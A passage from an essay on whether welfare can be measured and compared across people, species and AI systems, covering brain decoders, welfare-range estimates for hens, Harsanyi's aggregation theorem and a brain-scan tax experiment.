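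The hedonist's objection also applies to the results that favour the poor. All these experiments measured responses to small sums over a few seconds. The welfare a family gets from €500 depends mostly on how it uses the money, for example to heat the bedrooms in January or pay off a debt that keeps the parents awake. The best reason to expect a poor family to gain more is that it still has such problems to solve. How strongly people's brains respond to a coin or a dollar is little evidence of how the family would feel in a warmer house.

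### Making choices for other people

People often compare one another's welfare, so the brain must have some way of doing it. Alexander Soutschek and colleagues studied this process in *Neural reward representations enable utilitarian welfare maximization* (2024). According to Medical Xpress' *Study suggests the brain's reward system works to make others happy* (2024), the participants fasted for four hours beforehand. They learned what other people liked by watching them choose, then made decisions for groups whose members wanted different things.

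The participants could behave as if they were adding up everyone's preferences, weighted by strength, and choosing the option with the highest total. The researchers used fMRI to predict the strength of other people's preferences from patterns of activity in the participants' ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in processing rewards. The same patterns also represented the group's total. The participants seem to have put different people's preferences on a common scale, which counts against the idea that people cannot compare the strength of one person's preferences with another's.

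However, the scale was in the participants' brains, and they were estimating other people's welfare. Suppose a participant sees Ana choose an apple over crisps nine times out of ten, while Ben chooses crisps six times out of ten. The participant reasonably guesses that Ana's preference is stronger and picks the apple for both. If Ben felt everything five times as intensely as Ana, the crisps would have produced more pleasure in total, but the participant would have seen the same choices and had the same pattern in her prefrontal cortex.

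An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine argues that the brain's common scale of value answers some traditional objections to utilitarianism, but accepts that having such a scale does not make its results morally right. It also does not make them factually correct. If the city scanned its own budget officers while they considered the two districts, even a perfect decoder would show only which district the officers thought would gain more.

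## Comparing welfare across species

The fourth premise covers animals as well as people. Animals' brains differ from Ana's far more than Ben's does, and unlike people, they cannot rate how they feel from 0 to 10. Edgeworth wanted his sum to include every being that can feel, and a city that counts welfare wherever it occurs has no obvious reason to exclude animals.

Suppose the city has enough money left for one small project. It can build a shelter for 100 hens in a windy field, or pay for home help for one elderly man. For a year, the shelter would raise each hen's welfare by a tenth of her welfare range, and the home help would raise the man's by a tenth of his. An animal's welfare range is the distance between the best and the worst welfare it can have at a moment. If $R$ is the width of a hen's range as a fraction of a human's, the gains in units of one human range are

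$$\text{hens: } 100 \times 0.1 \times R = 10R \qquad \text{man: } 0.1$$

The hens gain more if $R$ is above 0.01. The city needs only a rough estimate of $R$, but it has to know whether $R$ is above or below 0.01.

### Sentience, position and range

To predict what the shelter would do, the city has to know whether a hen feels anything at all, where she stands between her own worst and best states, and how far apart those two states are by human standards. Call these the questions of sentience, position and range. Her expected gain is

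$$s \times R \times \Delta q$$

where $s$ is the probability that hens are sentient, meaning that they can feel, and $\Delta q$ is the share of her own range by which the shelter moves her. The example sets $\Delta q$ to 0.1 and takes $s$ to be 1.

Brain recordings are most useful for placing an animal's state within its own range. Researchers could record from a hen while she bathes in dust, eats her favourite food, or stands alone in a strange pen. They could then rank these conditions by her behaviour and train a decoder to reproduce the ranking. A recording from a windy field would show whether her state there is closer to the dust bath or to the strange pen. The decoder would have the same faults as human decoders, except that it would copy behaviour instead of ratings. It would also be unethical to put a hen through her worst possible pain to find the bottom of the scale. More and better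 experiments would reduce these problems.

They would not do the same for range. The decoder's scale runs from the hen's worst state to her best, so it would give the same readings if everything she felt were a hundred times weaker. This is a harder version of the problem of $k$, the value of one of Ben's points in Ana's. Ana's and Ben's brains were similar enough to make it reasonable to guess that $k$ was not far from 1, but the city has no such starting point for a hen.

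### What mice and people share

Some responses to unpleasant events are very similar in different mammals. In *Conserved brain-wide emergence of emotional response from sensory experience*, Kauvar, Richman and Liu (2025) blew puffs of air at the eyes of people and mice. Both blinked immediately, then kept their eyes partly closed. The researchers suspected that the blink was a reflex and the later closure a sign of emotion, so they gave both species ketamine, a drug that blunts emotion. The blink persisted, but the later closure decreased. Under ketamine, the four people in this first experiment still noticed the puffs they had called unpleasant, but were hardly bothered by them, and one found them entertaining.

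Mice cannot report displeasure, so the researchers looked for other signs of it. When they gave eight puffs in quick succession, the later eye closure built up over the series and faded slowly afterward. In a separate test, mice made less effort to get rewards just after a series of puffs, which would not be expected if the puffs triggered only an eye reflex.

The team then recorded from inside the brain, using implanted electrodes in patients and fine probes in mice. The analysis of the puffs included seven patients. In both species, a fast signal spread through much of the brain, followed by slower activity that persisted. Ketamine shortened the persistent activity but left the fast signal largely intact. In the patients, neither ordinary blinks nor the sound of a puff aimed away from the face produced the same pattern. The neuroscientist Nicole Rust told The Transmitter that the method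 overcomes an obstacle that has kept research on emotion behind research on memory and vision.

This is good evidence about position, because it gives researchers a signal that rises and falls with an unpleasant state in two species. It also bears on sentience. People's reports link the persistent activity to feeling bad, and mice show a similar pattern that the same drug removes, which makes it more likely that mice feel bad too. The experiment cannot rule out that the activity occurs in mice without any feeling.

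The study provides no evidence about range, partly because of how the researchers measured the responses. They divided each individual's later eye closure by their early blink. This is a sensible way to see what ketamine changes, but it removes differences in the overall size of the responses. The brain signals also had different units, because the patients' electrodes recorded voltages from large groups of neurons, while the mouse probes counted the spikes of single neurons.

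Only the timing has a unit that both species share. Kauvar and colleagues found that the activity built up and decayed roughly as a simple leaky system would. After the last puff, such a system follows

$$x(t) = x_0\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

where $x_0$ is the size of the response when the puffs stop and $\tau$ is the time it takes to fall to about 37 percent of that. Ketamine shortened $\tau$. Since $\tau$ comes in seconds, a researcher can say that one animal's response lasts twice as long as another's. Nobody can yet say the same about $x_0$, which is where any difference in intensity would have to appear. And the whole experiment concerned mammals, so the hens would need one of their own.

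### Monkeys and people who gamble alike

Choices offer another way to compare species. *Dynamic prospect theory* (Tymula, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared how humans and macaque monkeys gamble. According to the University of Tsukuba's *Unexpected Wins in Both Humans and Monkeys Increase Risk Taking*, 70 people chose repeatedly between two lotteries whose prizes and probabilities they could see. After a result better than the lottery's average payoff, they behaved as if they were more likely to win the next one, although each lottery was independent of the last. The monkeys did essentially the same.

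In prospect theory, the value of a chance $p$ of winning $x$ is

$$w(p)\,u(x)$$

where $u(x)$ is how much the gambler values the prize and $w(p)$ is how much weight the gambler gives to the probability. Tymula and colleagues let $w$ change after each surprise and found that this described the choices of both species better than the standard theory did. The University of Tsukuba adds that a lucky win changed how people perceived the odds, while the value they put on the rewards stayed the same.

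The choices do not establish the claim by JST, which funds this work through the Moonshot project, that monkeys and humans "feel similarly during the gamble". Dividing every $u$ by 100 would leave all preferences unchanged, just as halving Ben's numbers did. Two monkeys would therefore pick the same lotteries even if winning were a faint pleasure for one and ecstasy for the other, provided that their other rewards differed in the same proportion. The finding is also about $w$, which describes how animals judge odds, and has little to do with how much they enjoy winning.

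Species can make similar choices even if their utilities differ. In *Systematic comparison of risky choices in humans and monkeys*, Seak, Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues (2023) tested humans and monkeys on the independence axiom. Under this rule of rational choice, someone who prefers lottery A to lottery B should still prefer A after both are mixed with the same chance of some third prize. The two species made comparable choices, although the researchers estimated different utilities for them.

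Comparisons of this kind are still useful. If monkeys and people weigh risks by similar rules, recordings from monkeys can help explain human decisions, which is what most of these researchers want to do.

### Browning's lion and lungfish

Heather Browning, a philosopher who once worked with zoo animals, describes a smaller version of the city's problem. A zoo manager who wants to do the most good can afford either a heated rock for one lion or new logs for ten lungfish. In *Welfare comparisons within and across species* (2023), Browning attributes the difficulty of comparing the animals' welfare to underdetermination, meaning that several conclusions fit the same data. For example, an animal that reacts more strongly than another may feel more, or it may just show more of what it feels.

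Two otters she looked after, Paddy and Sneezy, illustrate this. Suppose researchers combine their calls and heart rates into one score. From their most hated condition to their most loved, Paddy's score runs from 15 to 350 and Sneezy's from 2 to 180. When given crayfish, Paddy scores 200 and Sneezy scores 100.

| What the researchers assume | How they compare the otters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both otters can feel equally good and equally bad | Paddy is at (200 − 15)/335 = 0.55 of her range, Sneezy at (100 − 2)/178 = 0.55 of his | They enjoy the crayfish equally |
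| The same score means the same feeling in both | 200 against 100 | Paddy enjoys it twice as much |

The first assumption is the zero-one rule for individuals, applied to animals. Browning thinks welfare scientists who compare species usually make this assumption without defending it. Either assumption needs support from anatomy or evolution. If two animals have inherited the same structures for producing feelings, they may well have similar ranges. If they have inherited the same link between feeling and heart rate, a given change in heart rate may indicate the same change in feeling in both.

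Agreement between independent signs helps too. If Paddy reacted more than Sneezy on every measure, from hormones to calls, it would be more likely that she really felt more. But this holds only if the measures have separate causes. If one signal from one brain region drove them all, ten measures would be little better evidence than one.

The same sign can also mean different things in different species. Browning's examples include urinating in a new place, which shows fear in rats but marks territory in mice. Tethering lowers stress hormone levels in bulls and raises them in pigs. Many prey animals keep quiet when in pain, because a cry would reveal their weakness to predators. A decoder trained on one species could similarly misread another, even if it used brain activity instead of behaviour.

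She thinks one or both of the assumptions will often be reasonable for two otters, but probably neither is for a lion and a lungfish. She concludes that current knowledge doesn't justify making such comparisons directly, not that they are meaningless, and she hopes that research on how brains produce feelings will change this. A hen and an old man fall somewhere between these two cases, since both are warm-blooded vertebrates but are separated by more than 300 million years of evolution.

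### How Rethink Priorities estimated welfare ranges

The most detailed attempt to estimate $R$ comes from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and donors. Its researchers studied 11 farmed species between May 2021 and October 2022. They assumed that hedonism is true and that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them.

The researchers had no way to measure intensity directly, so they began with what pleasure and pain might be for. Feelings might represent how good or bad something is, let an animal compare unlike things on a single scale, or help it learn. Each of these ideas suggests traits that an animal with a wide range of intensity might have. The researchers searched the scientific literature for more than 100 such traits, including parental care and reversal learning, the ability to switch to a new behavior when an old one stops bringing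 a reward. For most traits, they recorded only whether a species had the trait. They combined the results in several models and ran simulations to get a spread of possible ranges for each species.

The researchers then made two adjustments. The first allowed for the possibility that some animals experience more moments per second than humans do. The evidence for this is that a light has to flicker faster to look steady to some animals than to people. The researchers gave this adjustment only partial weight because they were unsure that flicker has much to do with the pace of experience. The second adjustment lowered each figure to account for the chance that the species feels nothing.

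| Species | Median | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

A human's welfare range is set at 1. The figures estimate $s \times R$, the probability of sentience times the welfare range, so a city that multiplied them by $s$ again would discount twice for uncertainty about sentience.

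The table's figures compare the intensity of feelings at a moment, so they do not mean that three chickens are worth one person. Comparing whole lives also requires lifespans. An animal with half the human range that lives for 10 years has about 6 percent of the lifetime capacity for welfare of a person who lives for 80. Lifespan does not affect the shelter comparison, because the hens and the man each benefit for a year.

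Rethink Priorities gives an example of how a charity might use such figures. It assumes that a caged hen is on average halfway from neutral to the worst she can feel, that a hen in a barn is only a quarter of the way, and that neutral lies in the middle of both the hen's range and the human's. With the median range of 0.332, moving 12 hens from cages to barns for a year would do about as much good as one extra year of healthy human life. With the 5th percentile, it would take 2,000 hens. The result also depends on where neutral lies. A range from −9 to 1 is as wide as one from −5 to 5, but a quarter of the distance from neutral to the hen's worst state would be 2.25 units instead of 1.25.

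The researchers call their estimates placeholders. Assuming hedonism and sentience, they put the chance that humans and these vertebrates have welfare ranges within a factor of ten of each other at 65 percent. Their method also gives bees a wider range than salmon, which they find implausible, but they let the result stand because they knew no principled way to correct it. The method may also be wrong about other pairs of species without anyone noticing.

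Missing evidence is one likely source of error. Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table*, which records the search for traits, lists many as unknown, especially for invertebrates. The gaps are worst for emotional traits, which matter most. Studies seldom show that an animal lacks a trait, so a low score often means that nobody has looked. The researchers treated unknown traits as evidence for a narrower range, which makes the estimates cautious in one respect. They accept that someone might reasonably cut the figures by a quarter or a half because so many of the known results are positive, and by about two thirds if they reject hedonism. Even after both larger cuts, a chicken's median would be about 0.055, and the 100 hens would gain 0.55 against the man's 0.1.

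A deeper doubt is whether traits can be used to estimate intensity. In a simplified version with ten traits, all of which humans have, hens might have six, and counting traits would give them a range of 0.6. If self-concept is one of the four they lack, and it matters ten times as much as each of the others, their score falls to 6/19, or about 0.32. The researchers say that learning something like this could change their results significantly. But no experiment has measured how much any trait adds to the intensity of a feeling, and most may add nothing. An animal might be poor at reversal learning and still be capable of agony. Browning points out that any such proxy assumes the same relationship between proxy and feeling in every species. The percentiles in the table don't account for the chance that this assumption is false.

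The project's results later became a book, *Weighing Animal Welfare*, edited by Bob Fischer. It proposes a method for comparing species and applies it. Its estimate for shrimp is 8 percent of the human range, compared with a median of 3.1 percent in the earlier table. That is a large change without any decisive new experiment, although the two figures are comparable only if both allow equally for the chance that shrimp feel nothing.

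### Counting neurons

A much simpler proxy is the number of neurons in the brain. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted about 220 million in the red junglefowl, the wild ancestor of the chicken. Humans have about 86 billion, so the ratio is roughly 0.003. If welfare range is proportional to neuron count, the shelter would produce a gain of only 0.03, and the man should get his home help.

Shriver's *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight* gives mostly practical reasons for using neuron counts to compare species. Counting neurons is better than ignoring animals altogether, and it produces a number that scientists can check and that correlates to some extent with mental abilities that plausibly matter. A more theoretical argument is that feeling a sharp pain in the left foot takes processing power, because the brain has to represent the body, register degrees of intensity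 and link both to action. A brain with more neurons may be able to represent more degrees of intensity.

The argument supports some connection between neurons and feeling, but not a proportional one. Write the relationship as

$$R = \left(\frac{N_{\text{hen}}}{N_{\text{human}}}\right)^a$$

Proportionality means that $a = 1$. If range grows with the square root of the number of neurons, $a$ is 0.5 and a hen's range is about 0.05, which makes the hens' gain five times the man's. The decision favors the hens when $a$ is below about 0.77 and the man when it is above, and no one has evidence that could distinguish an exponent of 0.7 from one of 0.8.

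If the intensity of pain were proportional to neuron count, African elephants, which have about 257 billion neurons, could feel pain three times as intensely as humans. Nearly all of those neurons are in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement. This suggests counting only the neurons that contribute to feeling. But that complicates the count, because someone has to decide which parts of a hen's brain correspond to the human cortex. Neuron counts also differ between people. Bente Pakkenberg and Hans Jørgen Gundersen found in 1997 that men have on average 16 percent more neurons in the neocortex than women, but hardly anyone would conclude that men feel pain more intensely.

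Rethink Priorities' *Why Neuron Counts Shouldn't Be Used as Proxies for Moral Weight* finds no straightforward evidence, within or between species, that differences in neuron counts reliably predict the abilities that matter for welfare. It recommends using the counts only in combination with other measures. Including neuron counts barely changes the result for chickens. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* gives a median of 0.327 with them, compared with the 0.332 above. But the two approaches differ by a factor of about 100 when each is used alone, so the answer depends largely on how one chooses to weight them.

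Economists have long wanted a common measure of well-being across species. In *Quantifying Animal Well-Being and Overcoming the Challenge of Interspecies Comparisons*, Budolfson and Spears argue that any full account of a decision's effects on well-being must include animals. They attribute the usual omission of animals partly to prejudice, but increasingly to the lack of a good method for putting animal and human well-being on the same scale. Browning cites their work as an example of comparing well-being by neural or cognitive complexity. In 2024, Budolfson, Romain Espinosa, Bob Fischer and Nicolas Treich described recent progress in estimating how much well-being different species are capable of.

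A cost-benefit analysis that leaves out hens in effect sets $R$, the weight given to their welfare, to zero. If hens feel anything at all, zero is harder to defend than 0.003 or 0.332. A rough proxy could therefore improve on current practice even if it is wrong by a factor of ten. It becomes dangerous when analysts forget how rough it is, which is easy to do once it is a single number in a computer program.

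### Could all ranges be equal?

The city could assume that $R$ is 1 instead of estimating it, but most philosophers who have considered the matter would object. In *Capacity for Welfare Across Species*, a review of a book by Tatjana Višak, Faria (2024) says the prevailing opinion is that species with greater cognitive or emotional abilities have a greater capacity for welfare. Višak (2022) argues instead that all beings with welfare have the same capacity for it.

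A hedonist has some reason to take seriously the idea that animals can suffer as intensely as humans. Human abilities add variety to pleasure and pain, since no hen enjoys an opera or dreads an exam, but they don't necessarily make either more intense. The worst pain a person can have probably doesn't require sophisticated thought, and being able to do algebra makes no difference during a kidney-stone attack. Thinking can even make pain easier to bear. A person knows that an injection will be over in a second, whereas a hen held by a vet may not know that the pain will end.

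Nothing in evolution seems to require species to have equal welfare ranges, because a weak pain can still override an animal's other motives if those are even weaker. Assuming equal ranges also has startling implications for small animals. If silkworms are sentient and have the same range as people, one silk farm could contain more suffering than a city's hospitals. The assumption therefore needs better support than a lack of evidence for any particular difference, although the silkworm example doesn't prove it false, because people's intuitions about silkworms may be worth very little. Rethink Priorities built a model with equal ranges but left it out of its estimates, partly because critics could accuse the organisation of biasing the results in favour of animals.

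If every just noticeable increase in pleasure is equal, as Edgeworth proposed, researchers could test whether species have equal welfare ranges by counting the steps between each animal's worst and best states. Rethink Priorities also tried a model along these lines, but excluded it because it needed assumptions beyond those of the rest of the project. The most obvious is Edgeworth's unproved axiom that a noticeable step is worth the same to everyone, which is riskier to assume for a human and a hen than for two humans.

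The city could also treat species' welfare ranges as equal for fairness, without claiming that they are equal. Browning mentions a rule under which a lungfish reaching its best possible state counts for as much as a lion reaching its own, even if the lion feels three times as much. She warns that such weights may be arbitrary and that a utilitarian would think they could give entirely the wrong result. Using them would also change the goal of the city's AI system, which is supposed to maximise welfare rather than treat species fairly.

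### A hundred hens or one man

With these values of $R$, the shelter's benefit ranges from a hundred times the man's to a fifth of it.

| Source of the hen's range | Range | Gain for 100 hens | Gain for the man | Who should benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ranges | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | Hens |
| Rethink Priorities, 95th percentile | 0.869 | 8.7 | 0.1 | Hens |
| Rethink Priorities, median | 0.332 | 3.3 | 0.1 | Hens |
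| Square root of the neuron ratio | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Hens |
| Neuron ratio | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.1 | The man |
| Rethink Priorities, 5th percentile | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.1 | The man |

The shelter seems the better choice because the man would gain more only if $R$ were below 0.01. Strict proportionality to neurons is the only method based on a specific biological fact that gives such a low figure, and there is little reason to accept it. The case for the shelter would be weaker with 5 hens, which would gain more than the man only if $R$ were above 0.2. Most of the rows favour the hens, but their number shouldn't decide the question, because anyone could add more rows of either kind.

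An AI system would probably handle the uncertainty by using the mean, which can rank species differently from the median because it gives more weight to a small chance of a very wide welfare range. In the estimates that include neuron counts, the median is 0.029 for shrimp and 0.087 for carp, but the mean is 0.19 for shrimp and 0.175 for carp. A city that used medians would help a carp before a shrimp, and one that used means would do the reverse.

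Averages also depend on the unit, as they did for Ana and Ben. If the city thinks a hen's range is equally likely to be 0.332 or 0.002 of a human's, the hens have the larger expected gain in human units (1.67 against 0.1), but the man has the larger one in hen units (about 25 against 10). People experience their own feelings directly, but not a hen's. This is some reason to hold the human unit fixed, but it does not prove that the human unit, rather than the hen unit, stays constant in value.

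No recording from the hens' brains would settle any of this. The city could learn from one that the shelter moves the hens by a twentieth of their range rather than a tenth, which would halve the estimate of their gain. But a twofold error matters much less than the hundredfold disagreement about $R$.

### Minds without neurons

A scale built on brain recordings cannot measure the welfare of a being without a brain. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that some existing AI systems may have welfare, namely language agents, which combine a language model with a memory and the ability to make plans. In one simulated town, an agent whose description included the goal of throwing a Valentine's Day party invited the residents and asked what they would like to do there. On many theories of desire, that agent wanted the party, and on a desire theory of welfare, its life might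 go better if the party succeeded. They also argue that an agent's welfare does not depend on its being conscious, which most hedonists would dispute. Whoever is right, an fMRI decoder would produce no reading for the agent, and a neuron count would give it a welfare range of zero. That zero would result from the choice of instrument and would not be evidence that the agent has no welfare. Fischer and Sebo (2023), in *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons*, describe comparisons between beings made of different materials as important and difficult but potentially tractable. A method for making them would have to start from what a system's states do, because the materials themselves could not be matched.

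## Adding up the readings and allocating by the total

Suppose researchers have solved every measurement problem, so that one point on a reading represents the same amount of welfare in everyone. The city still needs a rule for turning many people's points into one decision. The fifth premise allows several such rules, and the simplest is adding up the points.

Allocating by the sum can lead to uncomfortable results even with perfect data. Suppose the city can pay for one more place on a course of sleep therapy, which would raise Petra's welfare from 2 to 5 or Quinn's from 9 to 13. Quinn would gain 4 points and Petra 3, so maximizing the sum means giving the place to Quinn, who is already far better off. Bentham told his readers to add up gains and losses, but he never argued for adding them rather than combining them in some other way, as Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark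 debate on utilitarianism*.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding

John Harsanyi's 1955 paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, presents an argument based on his aggregation theorem about lotteries, meaning choices that could lead to several outcomes with known probabilities. The theorem has three conditions.

1. For each person, the ranking of lotteries from better to worse for her obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, the rules of consistent choice that let von Neumann and Morgenstern build a cardinal scale from gambles.

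2. The ranking of lotteries from better to worse overall obeys the same axioms.

3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for somebody, it is better overall.

When all three hold, the overall value of a lottery $L$, which produces outcome $x$ with probability $L(x)$, is

$$V(L) = \sum_i \sum_x L(x)\,u_i(x)$$

where $u_i$ is a suitably chosen utility scale that represents person $i$'s ranking of lotteries.

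The sum seems to come from nowhere, but Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that shows where it enters. Imagine two ways of tossing a coin for sleep therapy. With the first coin, Petra and Quinn both get therapy on heads and neither does on tails. With the second, Petra alone gets it on heads and Quinn alone on tails. Each of them has an even chance either way, so the coins are equally good for both people and, by the third condition, equally good overall:

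$$\tfrac12 V(\text{both}) + \tfrac12 V(\text{neither}) = \tfrac12 V(\text{Petra only}) + \tfrac12 V(\text{Quinn only})$$

If we set the value of treating neither to zero, the value of treating both is the value of treating Petra plus the value of treating Quinn.

Someone who cares about equality can reject this step, because the first coin always treats the two alike while the second guarantees that one of them goes without. Greaves accepts that people who think equality matters in itself have a principled reason to reject the third condition. Harsanyi's defenders can ask whom the first coin is supposed to be better for, since neither Petra nor Quinn has any reason to prefer it.

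### What the theorem adds up

Amartya Sen had a different objection, which the economist John Weymark later developed. The theorem adds up utilities derived from rankings of gambles, and the proof doesn't guarantee that these utilities are amounts of welfare. If a person's utility were the square root of her welfare, a city following the theorem would add up square roots and give Petra the therapy. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, traces the objection to the claim that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory is only ordinal, whereas Harsanyi's conclusion needs a cardinal scale.

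Harsanyi never quite answered this. He complained that Sen wanted to use people's utilities to evaluate policies while refusing to call them welfare, and compared this to a "camouflage operation". Greaves gives him a better reply, arguing that before decision theory, words like "well-being" did not refer to one exact quantity. People could say that one life was better than another, but they had only partly settled what it meant for one improvement to be twice as large as another. If so, Harsanyi was proposing a way to make "welfare" precise, not confusing it with utility.

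That reply may work as a defense of Harsanyi, but the city cannot use it, because the third premise says that a reading converts into a definite amount of welfare. If it does, the theorem leaves open a real moral question, whether to add up those amounts or their square roots. If Greaves is right that the amounts were never definite, the third premise is doubtful.

The theorem is still useful because it ties inequality to risk. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, which says that swapping two people's levels of welfare doesn't change how good an outcome is. Everyone's utility must then depend on welfare in the same way. Suppose Petra can have a welfare of 4 for certain or toss a coin for 0 or 9, which gives her 4.5 on average. Anyone who accepts Harsanyi's conditions and wants to add up the square roots of people's welfare has to say that the certain 4 is better for Petra,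 because $\sqrt{4} = 2$ and the square roots for the toss average only 1.5. If they think the toss is better for her because it gives her more welfare on average, they have to accept the plain sum of welfare instead.

So the case for the sum depends on whether people should be neutral about risks to their own welfare. This seems hard to believe at first, because it means that someone at 5 should give up that certainty for a coin toss between 0 and 10.1. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk reply that the theorem requires everyone to have the same attitude to risk, and that neutrality then looks like the natural choice because it is symmetrical. This supports the sum, but only weakly.

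### Priority to the worse off

Prioritarianism is the view that a gain in welfare matters more the worse off the person who gets it. One version adds up the square roots of people's welfare:

| | Before | After | Gain in welfare | Gain in square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petra | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.82 |
| Quinn | 9 | 13 | 4 | 0.61 |

The city could use a power other than the square root. If it adds up $w^a$, where $w$ is a person's welfare, Petra gets the therapy when $a$ is below about 0.76 and Quinn gets it when $a$ is above that. A scan cannot determine the right value of $a$, because choosing it means judging how much priority the worse off deserve.

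Unlike the plain sum, this rule also depends on where the scale's zero is set. If the city adds 10 to everyone's welfare score, the gains in the square root of that score become 0.41 for Petra and 0.44 for Quinn, so the therapy goes to Quinn.

In *Antiprioritarianism*, Greaves (2015) argues that the prioritarian claim is hard to make precise. Part of the trouble is that two people can agree to treat Petra for different reasons. One thinks her 3 points matter more than Quinn's 4. The other thinks steps near the bottom of the scale contain more welfare than steps near the top, in which case Petra gains more and the plain sum of welfare already favours her. The city has to decide which it believes. If it bends the calibration function for the second reason and then takes square roots for the first, it may count the same intuition twice.

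### People who gain a great deal or very little

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that always gains more from other people's resources than they lose by giving them up. Suppose €1,000 raises an ordinary resident's welfare by 1 point but raises one man's by 5, however much he already has. The city could produce 10,000 points by spending its ten million euros on ordinary residents or 50,000 by spending it all on him, so to maximize the sum it would give him everything. Under the square-root rule, if he starts at 10 and plenty of residents are at 4, the city would switch to them after giving him about €20,000.

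Utilitarians usually reply that such a being is too strange to test a moral theory. Parfit argued that people cannot really imagine a life worth millions of times more than their own, so their reaction to it is poor evidence. Nothing known about human brains suggests that one resident could keep gaining forever at the same rate. This is a fair answer to the extreme case, but maximizing the sum also moves money towards people who enjoy it only somewhat more than others do.

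Sen described such a case in *On Economic Inequality* (1973). A disabled man gets half as much welfare as his neighbour from any income. Suppose they have €60,000 a year between them, and the neighbour's welfare is the logarithm of his income in thousands of euros.

| Rule | Disabled man's income | Neighbour's income |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sum of welfare | €20,000 | €40,000 |
| Largest sum of square roots | €25,500 | €34,500 |
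| Best result for the worse off | €52,700 | €7,300 |

With equal incomes the disabled man would already have the lower welfare, and maximizing total welfare makes him poorer as well. Sen thought that a just division must give him more than half. The square-root rule fails this test too, so giving mild priority to the worse off does not solve the problem. Giving them absolute priority passes the test but leaves the neighbour with very little.

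The usual reply is that disability often makes extra money more valuable. A man who cannot leave his flat may gain far more from €5,000 for a ramp and a powered wheelchair than his neighbour would from a better car, and allocating by the total would then give him the money. Sen's example assumes that the disabled person gains less, so it is weak evidence about how most disabled people would fare under this rule. It still shows what the rule implies when someone does gain less.

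Depression comes closer to the example than most physical disabilities, since it is associated with weaker brain responses to winning money and often with less pleasure in ordinary things. Suppose a free pass to the city's pools and theatres would raise a depressed woman from 2 to 2.5 and her neighbour from 7 to 8. The neighbour would get the pass under the simple sum, and also under the square-root rule, where her gain is 0.18 and the depressed woman's is 0.17. An AI system that learned this pattern would repeatedly direct pleasant things away from people with depression.

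A utilitarian would say that the city is offering her the wrong thing. If treatment at the same price would raise her from 2 to 6, a city maximizing the total would pay for that before anyone's theatre tickets. This is a good reply, and it may well be true of many people whom health services now neglect, but it fails for people whom no available treatment helps. Some utilitarians would accept that result too, arguing that giving her the pass means denying someone else a larger benefit. The city would then have to tell her that it is spending less on her because she is ill.

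### An experiment with brain scans and taxes

*Using Neural Measures of Economic Value* (Krajbich et al., 2009), the most direct test of allocating money with brain data, avoids these questions. It studied the free-rider problem. For example, noise barriers benefit every household beside a motorway, including those that pay nothing. If the city asks each household what the barriers are worth to it and charges accordingly, each has a reason to understate the amount, and the barriers may never go up even if they are worth more than they cost.

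Economists have proved that no scheme relying only on people's reports can always do all four of these things: fund the good whenever it is worth the cost, make honesty everyone's best strategy whatever others do, cover the cost from the group's own payments, and let every member expect to gain by taking part. Krajbich et al. avoided this limit by adding information that people do not report.

In each of 50 rounds, the researchers assigned a participant in an fMRI scanner to a group of 5 to 25 people and showed her how much an abstract good was worth to her. The value was either low (up to $2) or high ($8 to $10), and the good cost $5 per member. She then reported a low or high value. If the group's reports added up to more than the cost, the group got the good, and she received her true value in money, minus a tax. A computer program predicted from her brain activity whether she had seen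 a low or high value, and she paid more tax if her report did not match the prediction.

The guesses need not be very good. In a simplified version, lying saves a person $T$ in tax, a mismatch costs her $F$, and the program is right with probability $q$. An honest person pays $F$ with probability $1-q$ and a liar with probability $q$, so honesty is cheaper when

$$(2q - 1)\,F > T$$

If $q$ is 0.6, the penalty has to be more than five times what a lie saves. Honest people would also pay it 40 percent of the time, which may deter people who dislike risk, although the real scheme shared any surplus equally among the group. In that scheme, honesty was everyone's best strategy when accuracy was above 55 percent, and everyone could expect to gain when it was above 60 percent.

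Before the main experiment, its ten participants heard that the program had been right 60 percent of the time in an earlier test. They reported low values honestly 96.5 percent of the time and high values 99.5 percent of the time. The scheme achieved 93 percent of the benefit that a fully informed government could have produced. The best scheme without brain data would in theory achieve 23 percent.

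The scanner contributed less than these figures suggest. In the main experiment the program was right 56 percent of the time, with a standard error of 4 points, which is hard to distinguish from chance. The participants received no feedback and thought it was right 64 percent of the time. They were honest because of what they believed about the scanner. Residents who compared their tax bills every year might learn how often the program was wrong.

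The experiment also needed much less than the city does. The researchers had set each person's value in dollars, so they could train and test the program against known values, whereas a happiness decoder has to learn from self-reports. The program only had to separate low values from high ones. Whether the group got the good depended only on what participants reported, and the scans affected only the taxes. The scheme added up dollars, as cost-benefit analysis does, without assuming that a dollar brings a poor participant as much welfare as a rich one. Almost any signal related to value would be enough, as Krajbich proved more generally in his doctoral thesis, and the paper suggests that pupil size might work.

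The value people place on real public goods may be harder to read from the brain. Khaw, Grab and colleagues (2015), in *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation*, asked people how much they valued environmental proposals. Their answers did not correlate with activity in the brain's valuation areas, either within individuals or across the group. For some participants, the answers correlated with activity in a region linked to cognitive control. People may have used different mental strategies, which would make a shared pattern hard to find. Still, a program that detects how much someone values a sum of money on a screen may not detect how much they value a clean river.

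### Points of life satisfaction in British policy

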